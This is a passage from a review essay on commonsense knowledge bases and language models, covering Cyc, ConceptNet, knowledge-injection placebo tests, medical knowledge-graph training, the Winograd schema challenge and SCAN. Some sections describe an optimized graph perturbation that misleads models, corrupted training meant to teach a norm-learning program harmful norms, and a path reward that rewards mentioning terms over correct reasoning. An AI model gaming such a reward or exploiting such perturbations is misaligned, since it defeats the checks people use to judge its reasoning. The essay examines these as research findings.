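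Quality is also a problem. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues spent $14,000 extracting 100 million triples from the stronger GPT-4.1. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues found that the triples were much less accurate than earlier benchmarks had suggested, with many inconsistencies, ambiguities and fabrications. The next version, drawn from GPT-5.1, has 38.4 million triples, according to *GPTKB 2.0* (2026). It is better at merging different names for the same thing and separating things that share a name. But *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that no triple comes with a source, and describes the result as an approximation of the model's beliefs, not a gold standard. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a web tool by Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, lets anyone build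 such a knowledge base from a model and topic of their choice.

The answers a language model gives also depend on how the program asks for them. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, asked a 24-billion-parameter model about six kinds of fact without letting it look anything up. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers. On the validation data, the model scored 0.43 when asked directly and 0.65 when the researchers designed a procedure for each kind of fact and allowed empty answers. For borders, the procedure checked for neighbours to the east, west, south and north, and allowed an empty answer for countries with no land borders, such as New Zealand. On the final test, the system scored 0.95 for borders but only 0.23 for the capacity of stadiums, many of which are obscure.

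### Can a model learn from its own knowledge base?

A knowledge base built only from a model's answers contains no facts about the world that the model did not already have in some form. If the model is wrong about the size of a stadium, the knowledge base will probably contain the same error and appear to confirm it.

Such a knowledge base can add new information if people have corrected it. West and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a model about 100 times smaller than GPT-3, on the strictly filtered triples. Raters accepted 87.5% of its inferences about new events, compared with 73.3% of GPT-3's and 81.5% of those from a similar model trained on human-written triples. The filter had added new information from 10,000 human judgements.

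More surprisingly, a student model trained on the unfiltered triples also beat GPT-3, with 78.4%. West and colleagues suggested that training had removed some of GPT-3's mistakes, or that specializing in one kind of common sense helped, but they left the question open. Because the student was a different model from GPT-3, the experiment does not show that GPT-3 would have learned anything from its own triples.

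The REAP results suggest one way that it might. If a model gives better answers when it works through a question in steps, developers could train it to give those answers directly. A program could also search the base for contradictions that don't come up when the model answers one question at a time. Either method would help the model make better use of what it has already learned, but could also reinforce its mistakes, as happened with NELL and the cookies. Statements that people wrote independently of any model also contain errors, but not the same ones, so they are more useful as a check.

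### Getting models to write logic

Most of these projects gave up Cyc's logic to get more statements. A language model that could translate English into CycL might make that sacrifice unnecessary. In the 2023 attempt described earlier, GPT-3's translation had a calendar date touching a blue object. Lenat and Marcus also found relations with the wrong names and the wrong number or type of arguments. Cyc can detect errors like these automatically, but those checks would not catch GPT-3's omission of "you", because a CycL sentence can be well formed without it.

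Correct CycL also requires detailed knowledge of Cyc's vocabulary. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), on a system that uses CycL, gives this translation of "Joe likes apples":

`(likesType Joe (FruitFn AppleTree))`

Anyone writing assertions for Cyc has to know that its term for an apple is "the fruit of an apple tree". A model has had little chance to learn such conventions because Cycorp has removed most of its public documentation.

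Later projects have given language models an easier task. In *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2025), conventional software produces several possible CycL interpretations of a sentence and translates them into English, and a language model chooses between them. *ABDA-NL* (2026) uses a model to turn plain English into formal rules, though not in CycL. The software accepts only well-formed rules that use terms it already has, and it shows the user the exact formal version of each rule. Published tests of newer models writing CycL are hard to find, so GPT-3's attempt is weak evidence about what the models of 2026 could do.

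*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which used a different hand-built system, OntoAgent. The team had spent three decades building it, and it has about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 word senses. They gave it a short text about replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. OntoAgent analysed what it could and listed the words it lacked, and Claude 4.5 proposed entries for them. For "holder", OntoAgent's analysis showed that it must be something a fuse can go into. Claude found the existing concept of a container and added that this one is used for holding. Claude wrote nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, and all of them passed the automatic checks.

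Those checks test whether an entry is consistent with the rest of the knowledge base, not whether it is true. The new concept for a power panel has a circuit breaker as a part, although the text mentions only a fuse. The circuit breaker passed because the checks accept any physical object as a part of a device. Nirenburg and colleagues want people to validate entries instead of writing them, but they have not yet measured accuracy on more texts or how much time this would save.

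### What a proof checker can certify

Mathematicians have a much better way to accept work from people who make mistakes. They use a proof checker, a program that verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, an early step towards the classification of finite simple groups, after about six years of work. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole classification, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, finished it in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. People still have to confirm that the formal definitions and final statement mean what mathematicians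 intend, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or AI, about the steps in between.

A checker could also verify that "Maria loves Tom" follows from "people love their children" and "Tom is Maria's child", but it could not verify that people love their children. In mathematics, a few agreed axioms support an enormous number of theorems, so a checker can do most of the verification. In a commonsense knowledge base, a large share of the statements are axioms. Most are also true only by default, so one parent who does not love their child does not refute the rule the way a counterexample would refute a theorem. Testing the rule requires finding out how often it holds.

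Language models have removed most of the work of writing statements down, but for now people usually still have to check which ones are true. West and colleagues allowed about 30 seconds for a rating task. At one statement per task and 2,000 working hours a year, checking 100 million triples once would take more than 400 person-years, about a fifth of all the work that has gone into Cyc. Agreement between raters in the same study was only moderate by the usual statistical measure.

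### A plan for an open successor

In 2025, more than 50 researchers met at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss what should come after Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues report that the participants overwhelmingly agreed that a carefully curated knowledge resource was needed. They wanted it to be open source under a permissive licence, to avoid the barriers that had kept Cyc out of most AI systems. A nonprofit foundation with academic and commercial members would run it, perhaps starting as a virtual institute.

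Chaudhri and colleagues base their proposal on the example of Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models. Contributors would publish modules of knowledge for particular tasks, and engineers could install one with a single command. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Contributors would write the modules in a language more expressive than triples. Candidates include s(CASP), the system for rules with exceptions, and Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Chaudhri and colleagues admit that Lean is hard for people without training in logic.

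The researchers wanted to automate every step they could. Language models would suggest knowledge, interview experts and translate their answers into formal statements, while people set the goals and validated the results. This division is sensible, but it leaves the slowest work to people, and the plan does not cover how much checking would be needed or who would pay for it. Organizing the resource around tasks should make its usefulness easier to measure than Cyc's. But it could attract modules on subjects with rules that are already written down, such as income tax, more readily than modules of common sense.

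The workshop participants also asked for public tests. Chaudhri and colleagues note that programs now do well on the Winograd schema challenge without the explicit common sense it was designed to test. They therefore want tests that examine the reasoning steps and pieces of knowledge behind each answer. Writing these from scratch would be expensive, so they suggest generating them from Cyc's knowledge base, which would require Cycorp's cooperation.

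## Does adding a knowledge base improve a learned model?

An open successor to Cyc would be easier to fund if it also improved language models. Researchers have tested for decades whether smaller knowledge bases improve learned models. The basic experiment compares a model's scores with and without added explicit knowledge.

A higher score after adding a knowledge base does not by itself show that the knowledge helped, because the change usually also adds parameters, training or text, any of which could raise the score. Researchers can test for this by replacing the knowledge with random facts or noise and keeping everything else the same. If the score stays just as high, the knowledge did not cause the improvement.

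### Rules as a starting point

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a method that turns hand-written rules into a neural network before training. For the rule "A is true if B and C are both true", KBANN creates a unit for A, links it to B and C, and sets the weights and threshold so that A switches on exactly when the rule applies. With weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, B and C together contribute 8, which exceeds the threshold, while either one alone contributes only 4. A condition that must be false gets a negative weight.

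Training then adjusts the weights as in any other network. The rules are therefore a soft prior, which enough examples can correct.

Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, used KBANN to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein and the parts it cuts out first. The network started from biologists' rules, which were only roughly correct but provided an initial estimate of which parts of the sequence mattered and which intermediate features to compute.

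The same three researchers also compared KBANN with an ordinary network on promoters, which mark where a gene begins. KBANN misclassified 4 of 106 sequences and the ordinary network misclassified 8. The rules alone misclassified half the sequences because they were so strict that no promoter satisfied them. The rules still helped as a prior, but a difference of four sequences is small.

KBANN had few rules, and they dealt directly with what the network had to predict. To use a commonsense knowledge base in the same way, someone would first have to pick the few relevant rules out of millions.

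### Cyc's categories as a bias

Cabral, Kahlert and colleagues at Cycorp used Cyc to help a program called ALEPH learn rules (*Converting Semantic Meta-Knowledge into Inductive Bias*, 2005). ALEPH does inductive logic programming, which means searching for logical rules that fit a set of examples. In one task, ALEPH had to learn where companies have their headquarters, using relations such as who a company's senior executives are and where people live. A sensible rule might be that a company has its headquarters in a region if one of its senior executives lives there.

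A program can combine the same relations in many senseless ways. Suppose a rule can mention a company, a person and a region, and has two conditions that each link two of them. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to fill in each condition and 81 ways to fill in both. If only companies have executives and only people live in regions, just one of the 81 makes sense. The rest include nonsense such as a region living in a company.

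Cyc already had limits on which kinds of things each relation can connect, and Cabral and colleagues wrote software that converts these limits into settings for ALEPH. The alternative was to guess the limits from the data. In a small family tree where Bob is both a father and a son and Carol is both a mother and a daughter, a program that guesses can put everyone in one category and lose the fact that mothers are female. A more cautious program can separate people into too many categories and never consider that a mother has a father.

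The settings speed up the search but do not help ALEPH choose between two sensible rules. They come from the definitions of Cyc's relations, not from its everyday facts. Cabral and colleagues presented the work as a first step towards Lenat's plan for learning on top of Cyc's existing knowledge, but it used only a small part of what Cyc's staff had written.

### Rules that examples cannot overturn

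Examples can correct KBANN's rules, which is an advantage unless somebody has corrupted the examples. Taylor Olson and Ken Forbus addressed that case in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023). Their program learns norms (what is permitted, required or forbidden) from what people tell it. Such a program may learn that hurting others is fine if enough people tell it so.

Olson and Forbus added moral axioms, basic prohibitions that testimony cannot remove. They also added rules of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that the program could derive further judgements from the axioms. They based their test on a moral development questionnaire that examines whether someone sticks to a moral judgement when others contradict it. With the axioms, the program still judged moral situations correctly after corrupted training. It could still learn conventions,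 such as what to wear, which do depend on what people say.

This is a good use of a fixed prior because the designers want the rule to hold regardless of the data. Few everyday rules should be fixed in this way. For example, a program should drop the rule "covered chairs stay dry" after enough examples of covered chairs getting wet on windy days.

### Attaching ConceptNet to a language model

From 2019 onwards, researchers joined language models to ConceptNet, the knowledge graph that grew out of volunteers' statements. Their main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, give the example of what kind of store a merchant has if they sell produce. The answer is a market. Most of these systems score each option as follows:

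1. The software joins the question and the option into one text.
2. It finds the ConceptNet concepts that the text mentions, such as "merchant", "produce" and "market", and extracts the part of the graph that connects them.
3. The language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the extracted graph.
4. A final network combines the two lists into a single plausibility score.

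The option with the highest score is the system's answer. During training, the software adjusts the networks so that correct options score higher.

The systems differ mainly in how they process the graph. KagNet (2019) examines paths between concepts in the question and those in the answer option, and learns how much weight to give each path. MHGRN (2020) passes information between neighbouring concepts over several steps. *QA-GNN* (2021) explains that a network of this general kind might suit the task because it can learn to carry out queries on a graph, such as finding the president of a European country that has never held the World Cup. Answering an everyday question would then be a looser version of such a query.

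Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, measured the gains from adding a knowledge graph to BERT, an early language model. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.4% without a graph to 56.9% with a path-based model related to KagNet and 57.2% with MHGRN. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it rose from 62.0% to 66.8% and 68.0% with the same two models.

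### Scrambling the graph

Raman and colleagues then tested whether these gains came from the facts in ConceptNet. They trained each model with the intact graph, froze the model, and tested it again after altering every link in the graph.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA: path model | CommonsenseQA: MHGRN | OpenBookQA: path model | OpenBookQA: MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model trained without one) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
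| Intact | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Links moved to unconnected concepts | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but 10 links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by an optimized scramble | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph's list of numbers set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the scrambling made almost no difference. The models did about as well with ten links as with all of ConceptNet, so the facts available during the test cannot explain the gain. On CommonsenseQA, however, ordinary scrambling removed the whole gain. Only the optimized scramble preserved any of it, just over half, although Raman and colleagues describe performance as holding up under scrambling.

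A separate program produced the optimized scramble by learning to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping the model's answers correct. For example, it changed "print, antonym, handwritten" to "print, not desires, handwritten". Because the program received feedback on the model's answers, it could search for nonsense that affected the model in the same way as the original facts. The result shows that the models do not use relations as people do, but it does not show that any nonsense would work as well.

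The results on the two tests probably differ because CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet. A model that uses ConceptNet on this test has something close to the notes people used to write the questions, which it would not have in ordinary use.

On OpenBookQA, the models kept 58% and 73% of their gains even when the graph's contribution was set to zero at test time. Training with a graph may have improved the language model itself, or the extra network may have made training more stable. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training a model on a scrambled graph from the start, rather than scrambling the graph after training.

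Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. Even with the intact graph, the paths' average usefulness rating was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but such low ratings are a problem for anyone who wants to use a knowledge graph to explain a model's answers.

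### Counting links

*GNN is a Counter?* (2021) tested a different part of these systems by replacing the elaborate network that processes the graph with a simpler method, the Graph Soft Counter. The counter gives each link a single number, passes the numbers along the graph and adds them up. The system then adds the total to the language model's score for the option. The counter did about as well as the elaborate networks, and sometimes better.

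The number for each link depends only on the relation and on the types of the two concepts. With 4 types of concept and 38 types of relation, there are at most 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 kinds of link. The counter has no separate information about merchants or fish, so it treats "merchant, at location, market" and "fish, at location, ocean" identically if both connect a concept in the question to one in the answer.

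This is strong evidence that the elaborate networks did little useful reasoning over the graph. The graph itself may still have been useful, because the counts depend on which links people put into ConceptNet. If someone has linked merchants to markets, and nobody has linked merchants to one of the wrong answers, that difference can be enough to pick the right one. But a system that uses a knowledge base this way needs only a record of which concepts go together and roughly how, so it would gain little from the quantifiers and exceptions that Cyc's staff worked hard to express.

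### Mismatched facts and noise

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the placebo test to a wider range of methods. These methods find the people, organizations or other things that a text mentions, look them up in a knowledge base, and feed the facts into the model along with the text. The paper compares matched facts with randomly chosen facts and, on some tasks, with random numbers as well. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalize both wrong and missing answers.

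| Task and method | No facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding medical terms (K-BERT) | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Finding financial terms (K-BERT) | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Classifying things named in a text (ERNIE) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Answering questions about a passage (LUKE) | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

The last three columns differ only slightly. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models could not interpret such large knowledge bases and treated every fact as noise. A little noise can help training by making a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

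The first column is less reliable because those scores come from earlier papers, whose training may have differed in other ways. Also, the random facts replaced the matched ones only in the final stage of training and in testing. ERNIE's initial training had already used matched facts, so the model may have learned something from them that the later random facts did not remove. Fu and colleagues note that adding knowledge at that earlier stage, which takes more computation, has had some success.

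As a remedy, the researchers replaced the large knowledge bases with a pruned one that records little more than each thing's name, type and general concept. Matched facts then did better than random ones. The content of a knowledge base can therefore matter if it is simple enough for the model to use. Most of the facts in these experiments were about named entities and medicine, though, so the results are only indirect evidence about common sense.

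### Facts in the prompt

Newer language models can read facts as ordinary sentences, without a second network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put facts from ConceptNet before 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions and gave both to Meta's Llama 2.

| Text added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% |
| Three unrelated facts | 54.0% |
| Three unrelated facts that form a path in the graph | 57.6% |
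| One fact similar to the question | 58.6% |
| The same, plus two linked facts about its main concept | 59.8% |
| One to three passages from Wikipedia | 54.6–55.0% |

Here unrelated facts lowered the score, so this gain does seem to depend on the content of the facts. But the gain is small. The best arrangement produced 36 more correct answers than no added text, and Kim and colleagues tried about 30 arrangements, so its score is probably partly due to luck. They emphasize their finding that unrelated facts can help if they form a path, but that difference is only nine questions and could easily be chance. ConceptNet did better than Wikipedia, which fits Lenat's view that encyclopedias leave out common sense, but a test based on ConceptNet would favour it anyway.

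In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) had language models write the commonsense knowledge. The task was to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first text might be that a woman has a very big grin, and the second that she has been shot. A model first writes a general statement, which the researchers call an axiom, such as that people who have been shot usually show signs of injury or distress. The same model then reads the axiom along with the two texts and gives its answer.

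The models tested were Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. SNLI, the easier test, uses short photo captions, while ANLI uses longer texts that people wrote to make models give wrong answers.

| Test and model | No axiom | Axiom always added | Axiom added only if rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| SNLI, gpt-oss | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| ANLI, Llama | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
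| ANLI, gpt-oss | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Always adding the axiom helped in two cases and hurt in the other two. The last column shows gains of 3.9 to 8.5 percentage points over using no axiom, but another language model rated how helpful each axiom was, and its prompt included the correct answer. An axiom that pointed to the wrong answer would tend to get a low rating, and the system would then keep the answer it had given without an axiom.

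Selection of this kind can raise a score even if the axioms contain nothing useful. If two guesses are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, someone who knows the answer and picks a right guess whenever there is one will be right 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the time. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in practice. Their last column is better read as an upper limit on what using these axioms only when they help could achieve.

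Adding axioms made the models less likely to answer "neither", which raised accuracy when one text did imply or contradict the other and lowered it when it did neither. On SNLI, gpt-oss's accuracy on the "neither" cases fell from 96% to 74%. In one example, a woman helps a girl with an experiment, and the question is whether a mother is helping her child. The axiom was that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child. That is a fair statement about mothers, but it doesn't imply that a woman who helps a child is the child's mother, as the model concluded.

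Chan and colleagues found a fairer way to decide when to use extra knowledge. On the training questions, they compared a model's confidence in the right answer with and without the ConceptNet graph. They then trained a system to predict from the question whether the graph would help. The system needs no answers at test time, and it improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA by up to 2.8 points over existing graph models.

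### Training on paths through a medical graph

Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could generate training data for language models. The large experiments closest to this idea are in medicine. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) used a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies that experts maintain. A path in this graph is a chain of facts. For example, diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, which can cause anaemia.

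Dedhia and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open model, on 24,000 multiple-choice questions generated from a knowledge base. Their software picks a starting point in the knowledge base, favouring those it has used least, and follows one to three links at random. A language model turns the path into a question about an imaginary patient, and a stronger model writes out reasoning that follows the path to the answer. Two models then check the question and reasoning, and the software keeps them only if they pass both checks.

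They tested it on 3,675 new questions that the same software had produced. The trained model outperformed the original one in all 15 branches of medicine, and also outperformed much larger models of the time, including OpenAI's o3. On tests from elsewhere, the results were mixed:

| Test | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| PubMedQA | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| MedMCQA | 69.3% | 71.0% |
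| Medical part of MMLU | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Much of the improvement on their own test may therefore come from its similarity to the training questions. The trained model may also have learned some of its medicine from the language models that wrote the questions and reasoning, not from the graph. In one published example, the path ends with nitric oxide as a treatment, but nitric oxide is not among the options and the correct answer is a different drug, sildenafil. The model that wrote the question must have added the step to sildenafil. A useful control would be to have the same models write 24,000 medical questions without a graph.

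Dedhia and colleagues ran one comparison that provides some evidence about the graph. They trained one model on 8,000 questions from single links and another on 8,000 questions from three-link paths, using the same amount of computing. The second model did better overall, especially on the hardest questions, but slightly worse on easy ones. This suggests that practice in connecting facts helped, although each three-link question also contained three facts instead of one.

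### Paths as rewards

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, went on to use the graph in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Part of the reward depends on how much of the path behind a question the model mentions in its reasoning:

path reward = 1.2 × (share of the path's terms mentioned) + 0.3 if it mentions at least two

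The maximum is 1.5, with a deduction for repetition. A correct answer adds 0.1, and a wrong one subtracts 1. Suppose a path consists of diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, and count each as one term:

| Model's response | Path reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions all three, right answer | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Mentions all three, wrong answer | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Mentions none, right answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

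A wrong answer that mentions every term gets a higher reward than a right answer that mentions none. The reward also does not depend on how the model connects the terms, so reasoning that anaemia causes diabetes would get the same reward as the correct chain. The reward mostly encourages the model to mention the relevant concepts and is at best a weak check on its reasoning.

Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on a model with 8 billion parameters:

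| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on questions and reasoning | 70.9% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 79.5% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, path reward only | 79.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, both rewards | 82.2% |

Training without the path reward produced 8.7 points of the 11.3-point gain, or about three-quarters. Adding the path reward produced the other 2.7. The path reward alone did nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, though the path often includes the answer. Combining the path reward with a version of the answer reward that did not penalize wrong answers lowered accuracy to 68.0%, below where it started. Because the results are so sensitive to such details, confirming the 2.7-point difference would require repeated training runs.

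The main claim is about chains longer than those used in training. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on chains of one to three links and then answered questions built from chains of four and five. It scored 7.5 percentage points higher on four-link questions than a model with only ordinary training, and 11.1 points higher on five-link questions, a gain of 25 questions out of 225. Only 1% of the test questions shared a full three-link chain with a training question, and the model did no better on those, so it was not simply repeating memorized chains.

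A longer path does not necessarily make a question harder, however. The model scored 89% on five-link questions, its best result for any length. In one of them, a teenager with bone cancer needs help regaining weight and muscle, and the correct option is about the risk that some anabolic steroids pose in pregnancy. The path used to make the question includes brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the model's reasoning. Knowing that such steroids can cause birth defects is enough to answer the question. Kansal and Jha show that their training improves answers to questions made from long paths, but not as clearly that the model has learned to combine five facts.

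They also do not report a placebo test. It would be simple to reward the model for mentioning terms from a different question's path and see how much of the 2.7 points remained.

### Specialist facts and common sense

These medical results are the most promising in this area, but they may not carry over to common sense. Dedhia and colleagues found that large general models did well on common conditions, such as cancers and heart disease, and less well on rarer ones, such as congenital abnormalities. An expert-maintained graph can supply facts about a rare disease that hardly anyone has written about. Text also leaves out common sense, but a model can often infer it from other things people write, while it is much less likely to infer which drug treats a rare lung disease.

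Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose extending the method to many fields. For each field, they would build a graph or another explicit structure and train small specialist models on it. Dedhia and colleagues had acknowledged that the method remains unproven in fields without a reliable graph. Common sense is one of these fields, because ConceptNet is unreliable and Cyc is closed to outside researchers.

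Cycorp would be well placed to run the missing experiment. It could generate everyday questions from Cyc, train a language model on them, and compare that model with one trained on the same number of questions from a scrambled copy of Cyc. Both models would have to be tested on questions from a source other than Cyc.

### Tools called at run time

A language model can also use explicit knowledge by calling another program while answering. *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (Wolfram, February 2026) argues that language models are broad but imprecise and need a general tool for exact computation and reliable data. Many systems already search existing documents and add what they find to the model's prompt. Wolfram's software instead computes new results and adds those, so it can answer questions that no document covers.

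The general argument is sensible, because a program that does arithmetic exactly is better at it than a network that predicts text. But Wolfram is describing his own company's product and reports no experiment. The tool also contains mostly specialist data and methods. Calling it does not change what the model has learned or how it generalizes, so the tool supplies answers rather than a prior, unless developers also train the model on the results.

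Some people consider tool-using models to be the hybrid of neural networks and symbols that Marcus had long called for, and Marcus made a similar claim in 2025 about models that write and run code. There is a good case for this view, since a model that can write code needs only one line for the number-copying task that Marcus's simple network failed in 1998. Belova and colleagues mention another example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which in 2024 combined language models with formal theorem proving and reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

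But Marcus also wanted a large store of explicit everyday knowledge, which these tools do not provide. A program can calculate how much rain will fall on a chair once someone has specified the wind, the cover and the angle of the rain, but it will not include the wind if nobody has specified it. The language model has to supply that detail, and it also decides when to call a tool. Most tool-using systems rely on the language model for common sense, whereas in the hybrid that Lenat and Marcus proposed, Cyc would check the model's answers against its own.

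## Do learned models generalize without a knowledge base?

Knowledge bases would matter less if learned models generalized well without them. Lenat predicted that the models could not. He gave a pair of sentences about police arresting demonstrators, in which "they" refers to the police when the verb is "feared" and to the demonstrators when it is "advocated". In 1995 he wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions".

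### Who "they" are

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the Winograd schema challenge, a test made of such pairs. They wanted sentences that people understand at once but a program could not solve by checking which words go together. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills cannot be pregnant, so a program could rule them out without understanding the situation.

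A public contest in 2016 offered $25,000 to any program that answered 90% of its questions correctly. The best entry scored 58%, and guessing would have given about 45%.

Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate, giving "because the police feared violence" and "because the demonstrators feared violence", and picked the version to which a language model assigned the higher probability. This simple method scored 63.7% on the standard set of 273 sentences, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about 40,000 similar sentences, and it scored 90.1%, close to human performance. None of these systems looked up assertions about police or demonstrators in a knowledge base.

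Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easier than Levesque and his co-authors had intended, because word associations alone pointed to the answer. Sakaguchi's team therefore designed their training set, *WinoGrande* (2019), to serve also as a harder test. They paid crowd workers to write new pairs and then removed those that a simple classifier could solve from patterns in the wording. The best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had, and people scored 94%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023.

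Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave models credit only if they got both sentences in a pair right. A program that always answers "the police" gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. Under this rule, language models without extra training did no better than chance. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which accepts that language models had beaten the test but not that this meant they had acquired common sense.

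Lenat's claim about statistics was too strong, since a system trained only to predict text can usually work out who "they" refers to. But many of these sentences have been online for years, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the system would handle an unfamiliar situation.

### New combinations of known words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed SCAN, the test with the invented verb "dax", to find out whether networks generalize systematically. It has 20,910 commands, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained the networks from scratch and varied which commands they held back for the test.

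| Commands held back for the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The networks could not use "jump" in a new combination, although they had seen "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of similar commands. "Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left".

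Researchers have since found several ways to solve this kind of problem, and they differ in where the prior comes from.

| Approach | Result | Prior and its source |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic components (Chen and colleagues, 2020) | 100% on all the SCAN splits they tested | Researchers built in operations on whole phrases |
| Practice on many small tasks (Lake and Baroni, 2023) | Over 99% on new combinations, but failure on longer outputs | The network learned it from tasks that researchers designed |
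| Prompting (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) | 99.7% on longer outputs | Researchers showed the model how to split up a command; pretraining supplied the rest |
| Scale (Redhardt and colleagues, 2025) | Success on other tasks with new combinations | Nothing specific to combining parts; the training data had to cover the parts well |

Xinyun Chen and colleagues had a neural network control a small symbolic machine, which stores partial results on a stack and can repeat or join whole sequences. Once the network has learned the action for "jump", the machine can repeat it exactly as it would repeat "walk". This is close to the operations over variables that Marcus wanted, although the system contains no everyday knowledge.

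Lake and Baroni's own solution used a standard network without symbolic parts. They trained it on many small tasks, each with a few examples. Words changed meaning between tasks, so "jump" might mean "walk" in one and "turn" in the next. Memorizing meanings was useless, so the network had to learn to infer each word's meaning from the examples and combine it with the rest of the command. It learned this prior, but only because Lake and Baroni had chosen tasks that all shared the same structure. It did not learn to produce longer outputs, which the tasks had not required.

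Denny Zhou and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 trained on code. With ordinary examples in the prompt, it got about 16% of SCAN's long commands right. They then gave it 14 examples that break a command into shorter ones, then build the answer from those. The model's training data also included a large amount of code, in which repeating an instruction works the same way whatever the instruction is, and may have included SCAN itself, which had been public for years.

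Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug argued in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that no special design is needed. They trained simple networks on tasks built from reusable parts and found that larger networks with more data could handle unseen combinations, but only if the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations. SCAN's hardest split deliberately violates that condition, because its training data never combines "jump" with other words.

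### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

SCAN tests new combinations within a fixed set of rules. Each puzzle in ARC, Chollet's collection of grid puzzles, has a new rule and assumes only the short list of priors described earlier.

Johan Sokrates Wind, who won the first ARC contest in 2020, wrote 142 operations on grids by hand, such as cropping and reflecting. His program searched for a combination that turned each example input into its output. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none when asked directly.

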